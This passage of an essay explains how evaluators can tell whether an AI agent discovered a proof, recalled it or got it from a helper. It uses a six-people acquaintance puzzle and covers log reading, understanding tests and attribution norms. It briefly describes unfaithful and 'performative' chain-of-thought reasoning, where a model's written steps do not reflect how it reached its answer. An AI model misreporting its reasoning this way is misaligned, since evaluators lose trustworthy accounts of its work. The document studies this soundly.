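The team also suppressed the ten strongest patterns of this kind at each position. In the most severe version, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, while accuracy on multiple-choice knowledge questions and sentiment classification barely changed. Anthropic therefore lists simple factual recall among the abilities that do not depend on these patterns. In the full results, however, scores on a set of trivia questions also dropped well below those of the smaller model, so a failure when the patterns are suppressed doesn't show that the model had been reasoning. Accuracy on mathematics problems fell much less when the model wrote out its steps, presumably because the intermediate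 results were then in the text.

These cases are much smaller than a proof, but many models have difficulty linking two facts or doing three operations without writing. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes models with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, that could not reliably beat guessing on a two-step question about birth years stated in seven short sentences. *ImplicitHop* (2026) tested much larger models with reasoning switched off. They could link three facts given in the prompt at least 94% of the time. When they had to recall the facts, accuracy was 37% to 64% for two facts and at most 12% for four or more, although they knew every fact separately. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that a model may retrieve the intermediate fact correctly and then fail to use it.

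*Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) found that information from a later reasoning step sometimes appears in the network before information from an earlier one. An evaluator who sees the answer appear before the intermediate steps therefore cannot conclude from that order that the model memorized it.

For a proof, these tools would be most useful just before the model writes down the key idea. But the lens mainly detects concepts that fit in one token, and "look at the larger of the two groups" is too long. Detecting the concepts also would not show whether the model invented the argument or recited it, because it would need the same concepts either way.

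### What such tools can support

Finding information inside a network does not show that the model used it. When Mouseli and Moayedi asked Qwen3-8B about a lock without letting it reason, its answer tended to reflect an outdated state. The answer also depended on different parts of the prompt than the agent's action did. Some researchers instead compare internal activity with the written reasoning as a whole. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) flags text as unfaithful based on differences between the two. But *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cautions that agreement with selected internal signals may cover only part of the computation.

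On December 3, 2026, Lindsey wrote that Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim for a full account of how networks work and now concentrates on research that can help with safety within about 18 months. A full account has proved difficult, but translating internal activity into text is going better. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such translation tools, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar change by Google DeepMind's team a year earlier.

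*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a translation method that trains one copy of a model to describe a piece of internal activity in words and another to reconstruct the activity from the description. Training rewards descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions, whether or not they are true accounts of what the model was doing. The descriptions became more informative with training, and the researchers checked important findings by other methods. An evaluator should also check important descriptions by other methods. A description such as "remembering a textbook proof" would be a good reason to search the literature again, but not enough to deny the agent credit.

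### Finding where the key idea came from

Most evaluators will have to rely on the log and the written reasoning. They can read them in this order:

1. Write down the key idea in one sentence, along with other ways an agent might put it.
2. Find the first place it appears anywhere in the record, including search queries, code and messages to subagents.
3. Read what entered the context window before that point, starting with the latest item and working backward.
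4. Look for failed attempts that lead up to the idea, and check whether it fixes what went wrong in them.
5. Repeat this for every other step that a skilled reader would find hard.

Suppose an agent working on the six-people problem starts by listing patterns and gives up because there are too many. It tries five people and finds the ring in which each person knows only their two neighbors. It notices that each person has two acquaintances and two strangers, asks what a sixth person would change, and sees that Ana must have three acquaintances or three strangers. This is fairly good evidence that the agent found the idea itself, because the idea came from its failed attempt to find a proof with five people.

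If the agent instead opens a page of party puzzles and its next sentence is "Fix one person", the evaluator should check whether the page contains the proof. If "Fix one person" is the first line of the reasoning and nothing relevant came before it, the evaluator can't tell from the log whether the model worked out the proof or recalled it. The argument is short enough that the model may have thought of it at once, but recall is more likely because so many textbooks print it.

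Failed attempts are not conclusive either. Training data includes forum posts with false starts, and *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) describes "performative" reasoning, in which a model keeps writing long after it has settled on its answer. An evaluator who has saved the context can check whether the attempts mattered by restarting the agent just before the idea appears, 20 times with the failed attempts in place and 20 times without them. If the idea appears in 15 runs with the attempts and 3 without, they probably helped the agent find it, while 15 in both sets would mean the agent did not need them.

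The table lists signs that a solution came from elsewhere. Each also has innocent causes.

| Sign in the record | Innocent cause | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| The key idea appears complete, with no attempts before it | The problem was easy for the model, or it did the work without writing | Fresh runs on unpublished problems of similar difficulty |
| The approach changes right after a tool result or message | The result showed that the old approach was wrong | Whether the incoming text contains the new idea |
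| Labels or terms do not come from the problem | They are standard in the field | Whether one source uses the same unusual set |
| The agent states the answer before any argument for it | It guessed from small cases and then looked for a proof | Whether it worked through those cases |
| A search query already contains the key idea | The agent had worked it out and was checking whether it was new | Earlier reasoning and messages |
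| The proof repeats a mistake from a published source | The mistake is a common one | Whether independent solvers make it too |
| Part of the record is missing | The harness summarized old text, or logging failed | The harness's own copy of the context |

Several signs can have the same innocent cause, so counting them separately can be misleading. If a provider releases only a summary of the written reasoning, the key idea may appear without explanation, failed attempts may be missing, and the answer may seem to come too early, even though the full text contains hours of work. The evaluator should ask for the full text before treating any of these signs as evidence against the agent.

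## Building and running the understanding test

A record of the run may show where the key idea came from, but not whether the agent could use it again. To learn that, an evaluator has to question the agent, and choosing good questions requires some account of what it means to understand why something is true.

### What understanding a proof involves

Philosophers widely agree that a person can memorize a correct explanation without understanding it. A student could memorize the sentence "the trio exists because three people know Ana or three are strangers to her" and have no idea why the second half implies the first. The philosopher Alison Hills calls what the student lacks *cognitive control*. On her account, someone who understands why a claim is true can follow another person's explanation of it, explain it in their own words, draw the conclusion from the reason, and supply the reason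 when given the conclusion. They can also draw conclusions and supply reasons in similar cases.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) describes a dispute over whether the abilities involved in understanding are distinctive. Catherine Elgin and others give the example of car mechanics, who can make sense of an engine they have never seen and anticipate what will happen if one part changes. Emily Sullivan and Kareem Khalifa reply that ordinary knowledge already requires abilities. For example, to know that a traffic light is red, a driver must be able to tell when it is not. Khalifa calls the abilities involved in understanding "especially unspecial". An evaluator doesn't need to settle this dispute, because both sides expect a person who understands to have such abilities.

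Asking the agent whether it understands would be a poor substitute for testing its abilities. The psychologist Frank Keil argues that people often wrongly believe they understand how a helicopter gets its lift or how pedals drive a bicycle.

Teachers of mathematics have described these abilities more specifically. In *An assessment model for proof comprehension in undergraduate mathematics*, Mejia-Ramos, Fuller and colleagues (2012) distinguish two kinds of understanding. One covers a proof's individual statements and how each follows from others, and the other covers its main ideas, parts, method and relation to examples. Mathematicians they consulted added that a student who understands a proof can recognize where it stops being routine and see why the obvious approach fails. The paper also suggests giving students a bad choice for some quantity in the proof and asking why the argument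 would then fail, so that they cannot answer by matching symbols.

Five types of question cover most of this ground. Each has a shortcut that the examiner should try to block.

| Type of question | Ability it tests | Shortcut | How to block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain a step | Explaining in one's own words | Repeating a textbook's commentary | Ask how the step applies to a new example |
| Find a planted error | Following someone else's explanation | Noticing that the text differs from a memorized one | Reword the correct steps too |
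| Drop an assumption | Seeing what the conclusion depends on | Always answering that the proof fails | Include assumptions the proof doesn't need |
| Solve a variant | Drawing conclusions in similar cases | Recalling the solution to the variant | Generate new numbers |
| Predict where the method fails | Giving the right reason in similar cases | Recalling a well-known limit | Ask which sentence fails, and why |

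### The boundary decides what the examiner must exclude

The table lists the rival explanations that remain under each boundary, with a control for each.

| Boundary | What counts as the agent's own | Rival explanation | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | What the bare model works out, including in its written reasoning | A solver computed the answers | Switch off every program |
| | | Another agent or a person supplied them | Block all messages except the examiner's |
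| | | The agent looked them up | Remove network access and saved files |
| Solver | The same, plus what its solvers compute | Another agent or a person supplied the answers | Run the solvers on a machine with no outside connection |
| | | The agent looked them up | Remove network access and saved files |
| | | A solver's library contained the solution | Delete the theorem and its close relatives from the library |
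| Subagent | The same, plus what the agents it launches work out | A person, or an agent it did not launch, supplied the answers | Put the whole team on one closed network |
| | | A member of the team looked them up | Ban retrieval for every member |
| | | A solver's library contained the solution | Delete the theorem and its close relatives from the library |
| Full system | The same, plus finding and applying text, but not the reasoning in that text | Someone else had already written the answers | Write new questions and keep them private |
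| | | A person or an outside agent replied live | Replace the live web with a dated offline copy |
| Any of the four, if the model may have memorized the solution | The recall, but not the reasoning it recalls | The model recited prepared answers | Write new questions with new numbers |
| | | The model recited the solution itself | Use an unpublished problem and search the literature for relatives |

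An evaluator needs these controls during the examination to certify that the agent *understands* a proof, and during the run as well to certify that the agent *found* it.

### An examination on the six people

The following eight questions cover all five types. Most of the answers are in textbooks, so the notes say how much each one proves.

1. *Why can the proof treat only the case in which three people know Ana?* Swapping "knows" and "is a stranger to" turns the other case into this one and leaves the claim unchanged. Every textbook proof includes this remark.

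2. *Why are five people not enough, and which sentence of the proof fails?* Seat five people in a ring in which each knows only the two neighbors. The sentence that fails is "at least three know her or at least three are strangers to her", because four others can split two and two. The ring is textbook material.

3. *How many such trios must there be?* At least two. For each person, count the pairs of others in which she knows one and not the other. If she knows two of the five others, or three, there are 2 × 3 = 6 such pairs, and otherwise there are fewer, so the total for six people is at most 36. Every trio of mixed relationships contributes exactly two to this total. At most 18 of the 20 trios are therefore mixed, which leaves at least two. Two separate groups of three friends have exactly two. This is a standard exercise.

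4. *What is wrong with this proof that there are two trios? "The argument about Ana gives one trio, and the same argument about Ben gives another."* Both arguments may lead to the same trio. The conclusion is true, so knowing the theorem does not help an agent find the error. Textbooks are less likely to contain this question than the three before it.

5. *What if knowing someone can be one-way?* The claim fails, and a larger group does not rescue it. If every pair consists of a fan and a celebrity, no three people all know each other and no three are all strangers. The proof fails where it says that each of the others either knows Ana or is a stranger to her. With 17 people, some trio must be all mutual, all strangers or all one-way. The result for 17 is textbook material, but the agent has to notice that it applies.

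6. *Six people know 3, 3, 3, 2, 2 and 1 of the others. How many trios are all acquaintances or all strangers?* Exactly three. The six people contribute 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 and 4 to the count in question 3, which makes 34, so 17 trios are mixed. The method is in textbooks, but the examiner can generate new numbers.

7. *Does starting from one person give the smallest group that must contain three mutual acquaintances or four mutual strangers?* No. It gives ten, but nine are enough. With nine people, the argument for ten still works if anyone knows at least four others or is a stranger to at least six. If no one does, everyone knows exactly three others. Adding up everyone's acquaintances then gives 27, which is impossible because the sum counts each acquaintance twice. Eight people are too few, as a round table shows if each person knows only the two neighbors and the person opposite. All of this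 is in textbooks.

8. *Suppose nobody recorded whether Ben and Cara know each other. Must there still be a suitable trio that does not contain both of them?* No. Put Ben in the ring of five, and give Cara the same relationships as Ben with the other four. Specialists know this fact, but it is less common in textbooks than the ring itself.

An agent that has merely memorized a good textbook could probably answer questions 1, 2, 3 and 7, so questions 4, 5, 6 and 8 should count for more. The examiner should replace those four once they are public.

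Under the solver boundary, a short program can find the ring in question 2 and the minimum of two trios in question 3, so those answers count toward understanding only if the agent can also explain why they are right.

### What a pass is worth

A pass supports an explanation to the extent that the explanation made a pass likely. Suppose an evaluator starts with a 50% probability that the agent derived the proof itself, 30% that it recalled the text, and 20% that it had a live helper who can also answer the examiner's questions. Suppose these three kinds of agent pass the examination 80%, 10% and 70% of the time, respectively. These figures are illustrative because nobody has measured the real ones.

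To update the probabilities after a pass, the evaluator multiplies each starting probability by the matching pass rate, then divides each product by the sum of the products. Without isolation, the products are 0.40, 0.03 and 0.14, which add up to 0.57. Isolating the agent might cut the pass rate with a helper from 70% to 5%, which would lower the sum to 0.44.

| Explanation | Starting probability | Pass rate | After a pass | Pass rate in isolation | After a pass in isolation |
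|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own derivation | 0.5 | 0.8 | 70% | 0.8 | 91% |
| Recall | 0.3 | 0.1 | 5% | 0.1 | 7% |
| Live helper | 0.2 | 0.7 | 25% | 0.05 | 2% |

The first examination doesn't help rule out the helper, whose probability rises from 20% to 25%. Adding questions would not change this much. If the agent passed a second, equally hard examination without isolation, and the two results were independent given the explanation, the figures would be 76%, 1% and 23%. A single examination in isolation does far more to rule out the helper.

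Now suppose the helper is a subagent that the agent launched, and the evaluator has chosen the subagent boundary. The helper's reasoning then counts as the agent's own, so the evaluator calculates (0.40 + 0.14) / 0.57. The first result, without isolation, already gives this figure, 95%. The questions and answers are the same, but the claim is now about the agent and its subagent together.

The 10% pass rate for recall is the most doubtful of these figures. It fits an agent that can recite the proof and do little else, but current models that recall a textbook proof can often explain it too. If such an agent passes 70% of the time, a pass in isolation means only a 65% probability that the agent derived the proof itself, and a 34% probability that it recalled it. Harder questions will not fully solve this, because the agent may understand the proof it recalled.

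An unpublished problem lowers the starting probability that the agent recalled the solution. If that probability falls to 2%, there might be a 70% chance that the agent derived the solution itself and a 28% chance that a helper supplied it. Passing the test in isolation then raises the probability that the agent derived it to about 95%, even though an agent that recalled the solution would pass 70% of the time.

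### When good explanations mislead

A teacher can judge a student from a few questions because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will make the same mistake in every haiku. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that examiners cannot assume language models' misunderstandings are limited in this way.

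"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" defines an *interpretation* of a concept as a function *f* that labels every relevant example or statement valid or invalid. A *keystone* is a smallest set of questions such that any person whose interpretation matches the correct one, *f*\*, on those questions matches it everywhere. A model has *potemkin understanding*, named after the fake villages, if its interpretation matches *f*\* on the keystone but differs elsewhere. A keystone for people is therefore a valid test of models only if models misunderstand concepts in the ways people do.

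The researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. They then tested whether models that had defined a concept correctly could recognize examples of it, produce one, and edit a text so that it became an example or stopped being one. The reported failure rates were 0.55 for recognizing examples and 0.40 for each of the other two tasks. GPT-4o, for instance, explained an ABAB rhyme scheme clearly, wrote lines that did not rhyme, and then recognized that they didn't.

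*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that students also memorize definitions they cannot apply, and that the experiment had no human comparison group. It also objects that the researchers doubled the error rates. They doubled the recognition rate, which was actually about 28%, because guessing gives 50% and they wanted a score of 1 to mean chance performance. But the post halves the figures for producing and editing as well, which seems to be a mistake, because the paper's note on its results mentions scaling only the recognition figures. The lack of a human comparison is the more serious objection, though the post also expresses doubt that people would fail 20% to 30% of the time.

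Mancoridis and colleagues also had models check their own work. In one case, Claude correctly answered a question it had written about third cousins, then marked the answer wrong. When the researchers required correct answers to some recognition questions as well as a correct definition, performance on further questions improved only modestly. A few application questions may therefore not be enough to show understanding.

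These models are long outdated, and so are those in some later studies of the same gap. *Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) describes models, including Claude Sonnet 4, that could explain how to compare decimals but could not reliably compare 9.11 with 9.9. *TempoBench* (2025) tested whether models could simulate a process step by step and identify which conditions mattered. Leading models of the time got 75% to 96% of the steps right, but at most 66% of the conditions they named were correct. That result is directly relevant to questions about dropping an assumption, since an agent may follow every line of a proof without knowing which conditions the proof needs.

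In *How Far Are We?* (2026), a study of mathematical modeling contests, models did best at identifying and formulating the problem, and their scores fell steadily in the later stages. This is weaker evidence of a gap between explaining and doing, because the later stages may simply be harder.

The failure rates probably do not apply to the best models of late 2026, but there is still reason to test use as well as explanation. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) contrasts a skilled craftsman who cannot explain her skill with a language model that produces fluent explanations whether or not they match what it did. A test of explanation alone would underrate the craftsman and could overrate the model.

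Examiners can also underrate a model. Van Duijn and colleagues distinguish *competence*, an underlying ability, from *performance*, how that ability shows on a particular occasion. For example, a model that fails a test because it cannot answer in the required format may still assign high probabilities to the right answers. They add that human participants often get instructions and practice trials that models don't get. An examiner should therefore give the agent a practice question first. If the agent then answers a test question wrongly, the examiner should ask it in another form before concluding that the agent doesn't understand.

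### Understanding gained after the solution

If an agent downloads the proof about Ana, studies it for an hour, and then answers all eight questions correctly, the answers may be its own even though someone else wrote the proof.

Philosophers disagree about how much it matters where understanding comes from. Jonathan Kvanvig imagines a reader whose dyslexia happens to turn every error in a bad history book into a truth. He thinks the reader could come to understand the history, despite the extraordinary luck. Duncan Pritchard and others object that understanding must come from a reliable source or method. Pritchard and Hills still allow some luck, as when someone happens to consult the only honest source among many misleading ones.

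Philosophers also disagree about whether one person can pass understanding to another. Myles Burnyeat held that telling people something can give them knowledge but does not give them understanding in the same way. Stephen Grimm answers that the single word "traffic" can make someone understand why a friend is late, if the listener already has the right background. The agent with the downloaded proof should satisfy most of these philosophers, since the source was reliable and the agent can now do what Hills requires.

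People do this too. OpenAI published a 49-page proof of a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis in October 2026. Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann* reports that the mathematician Maksym Radziwiłł said a few weeks later that he had reduced the argument to half a page. Shortening a proof that much is excellent evidence that someone understands it, but not that they found it.

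If the goal is for a model to find a solution through its own reasoning, studying the solution afterward cannot meet it. An evaluator can estimate how much the understanding test reveals about discovery by giving the same test to fresh copies of the model that have only read the proof. For example, the copy that produced the proof might answer 18 of 20 questions correctly. If the readers average 17, that score shows that the model can understand the proof but is almost no evidence of who found it. If the readers average 8, the original copy has something that reading did not supply. This might be experience from the search or an explanation from a helper, and the evaluator would need the log to tell which.

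A copy of the agent without the context from the run may fail the same exam. The evaluator should state whether the agent had access to the proof during the exam, as schools do when they distinguish open-book from closed-book exams.

### Tao's rule and the Leiden Declaration

Mathematicians have proposed a similar test for people who publish proofs found with AI. Tao suggests that authors should not publish a result unless they can convincingly show they could give a clear, expert-level talk on it, with correct mathematics and proper credit to earlier work. He would regard a proof that no human can properly explain as incomplete, even if a computer has verified it.

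The rule follows from his view of what mathematics is for. He argues that solving a problem was a good stand-in for other goals, such as developing techniques and training students, as long as people had to achieve those goals to solve it. AI can now produce verified proofs faster than anyone can absorb them, so it can solve a problem without achieving those goals.

The Riemann hypothesis is the obvious case. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that the 17 million lines of Lean are too much for anyone to digest. According to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, Levent Alpöge's attempt at a readable version was more than 250,000 pages long, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release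 the proof without fully understanding it. Radziwiłł said it does not answer "why?" at all. Tao said it would take time to digest, but noted there is at least a human author to consult.

By Tao's rule, Alpöge should have waited. But waiting would have delayed other mathematicians, who can already use the theorem and work on simplifying its proof. In the letter that thezvi reprints in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge predicts that the argument "will be massively simplified, likely immediately." A journal could address both concerns by listing such a result as verified but unexplained until someone can give the talk.

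Tao's rule tests whether an author understands an argument, but passing gives little evidence of who discovered it. An author could pass whether they found the argument alone or learned all of it from Claude. The rule's requirement to give proper credit does concern origin, but a speaker can credit only sources that someone has identified. A talk is also easier to prepare for than an examination, because the speaker chooses the topics. An AI agent can write a fluent lecture on almost anything, so the questions afterward would be more useful than the talk itself.

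Tao also warns that AI can polish a proof too much. Human authors tend to leave signs of difficulty, such as a lemma written with unusual care, and readers can use these to see where to slow down. A polished text can make hard and routine steps look equally easy. An examiner could ask the agent which step was hardest and what fails without it. The mathematicians told Mejia-Ramos and colleagues that they look for something close to this.

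The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) concentrates on disclosure. A working group wrote it after a conference in the Netherlands, and the International Mathematical Union has endorsed it. It asks mathematicians to include a section in their papers on the tools and computing they used, to make an active effort to credit the sources of a result, and to say openly when they cannot. It also suggests that professional organizations might require human descriptions of the central arguments that automated tools produce. Tao's essay, for example, briefly discloses that he used AI to search the literature, generate diagrams, complete text, and turn his slides into a paper.

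The declaration also holds that credit and responsibility belong to people and should not go to automated systems. An agent can still be judged to have found a proof if authorship is treated separately from the origin of ideas. Authorship determines who is responsible for errors, and an AI agent cannot take on that responsibility in the way a mathematician can. A verdict about reasoning concerns which system produced which idea. Disclosure makes such a verdict possible, but a list of tools is not enough, because "we used Claude" could mean anything from correcting the grammar to finding the central argument.

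### Running the test and writing the verdict

The evaluator can now put the pieces together:

1. Before the run, write down the claim, the boundary and the pass mark. Draft the questions and keep them off any service that stores conversations.
2. When the agent finishes, save its context and cut off everything outside the boundary.
3. Ask each question in a separate copy restored from that context, so that one question cannot give away the answer to another.
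4. Follow up on the agent's own answers, which nobody could have prepared for in detail.
5. Give the same questions to fresh copies that have read the proof, and to others that have not. If copies that haven't read it do just as well, the questions don't test understanding of this proof.
6. Ask graders to mark all the answers without knowing which copy wrote them.
7. Publish the questions, the answers and the failures with the verdict.

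For a team, the examiner restores each member that worked on the proof. Under the full-system boundary, the examiner also has to decide and report whether the agent may search during the examination.

The verdict should name the parts of the system that count as the agent, the claim, the conditions and whatever remains uncertain. For an unpublished problem with a complete log, it might read:

> "The agent found the attached proof and understands it, under the solver boundary. 'The agent' means this version of the model, its written reasoning, and a Python interpreter with no network connection, running for up to four hours on one machine. It received only the problem statement. The central idea develops from two failed attempts in its log, and an expert found no closely similar proof in the literature. The agent answered 18 of 20 new questions correctly in isolation, with its own proof available.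 It may have learned parts of the method in training."

For the six-people problem, the same system could earn only a narrower verdict:

> "The agent understands why any six people include three mutual acquaintances or three mutual strangers, under the solver boundary defined above. It answered seven of eight questions correctly and explained its answers, working in isolation with the proof available. We do not certify that it found the proof, which has been in textbooks for decades."
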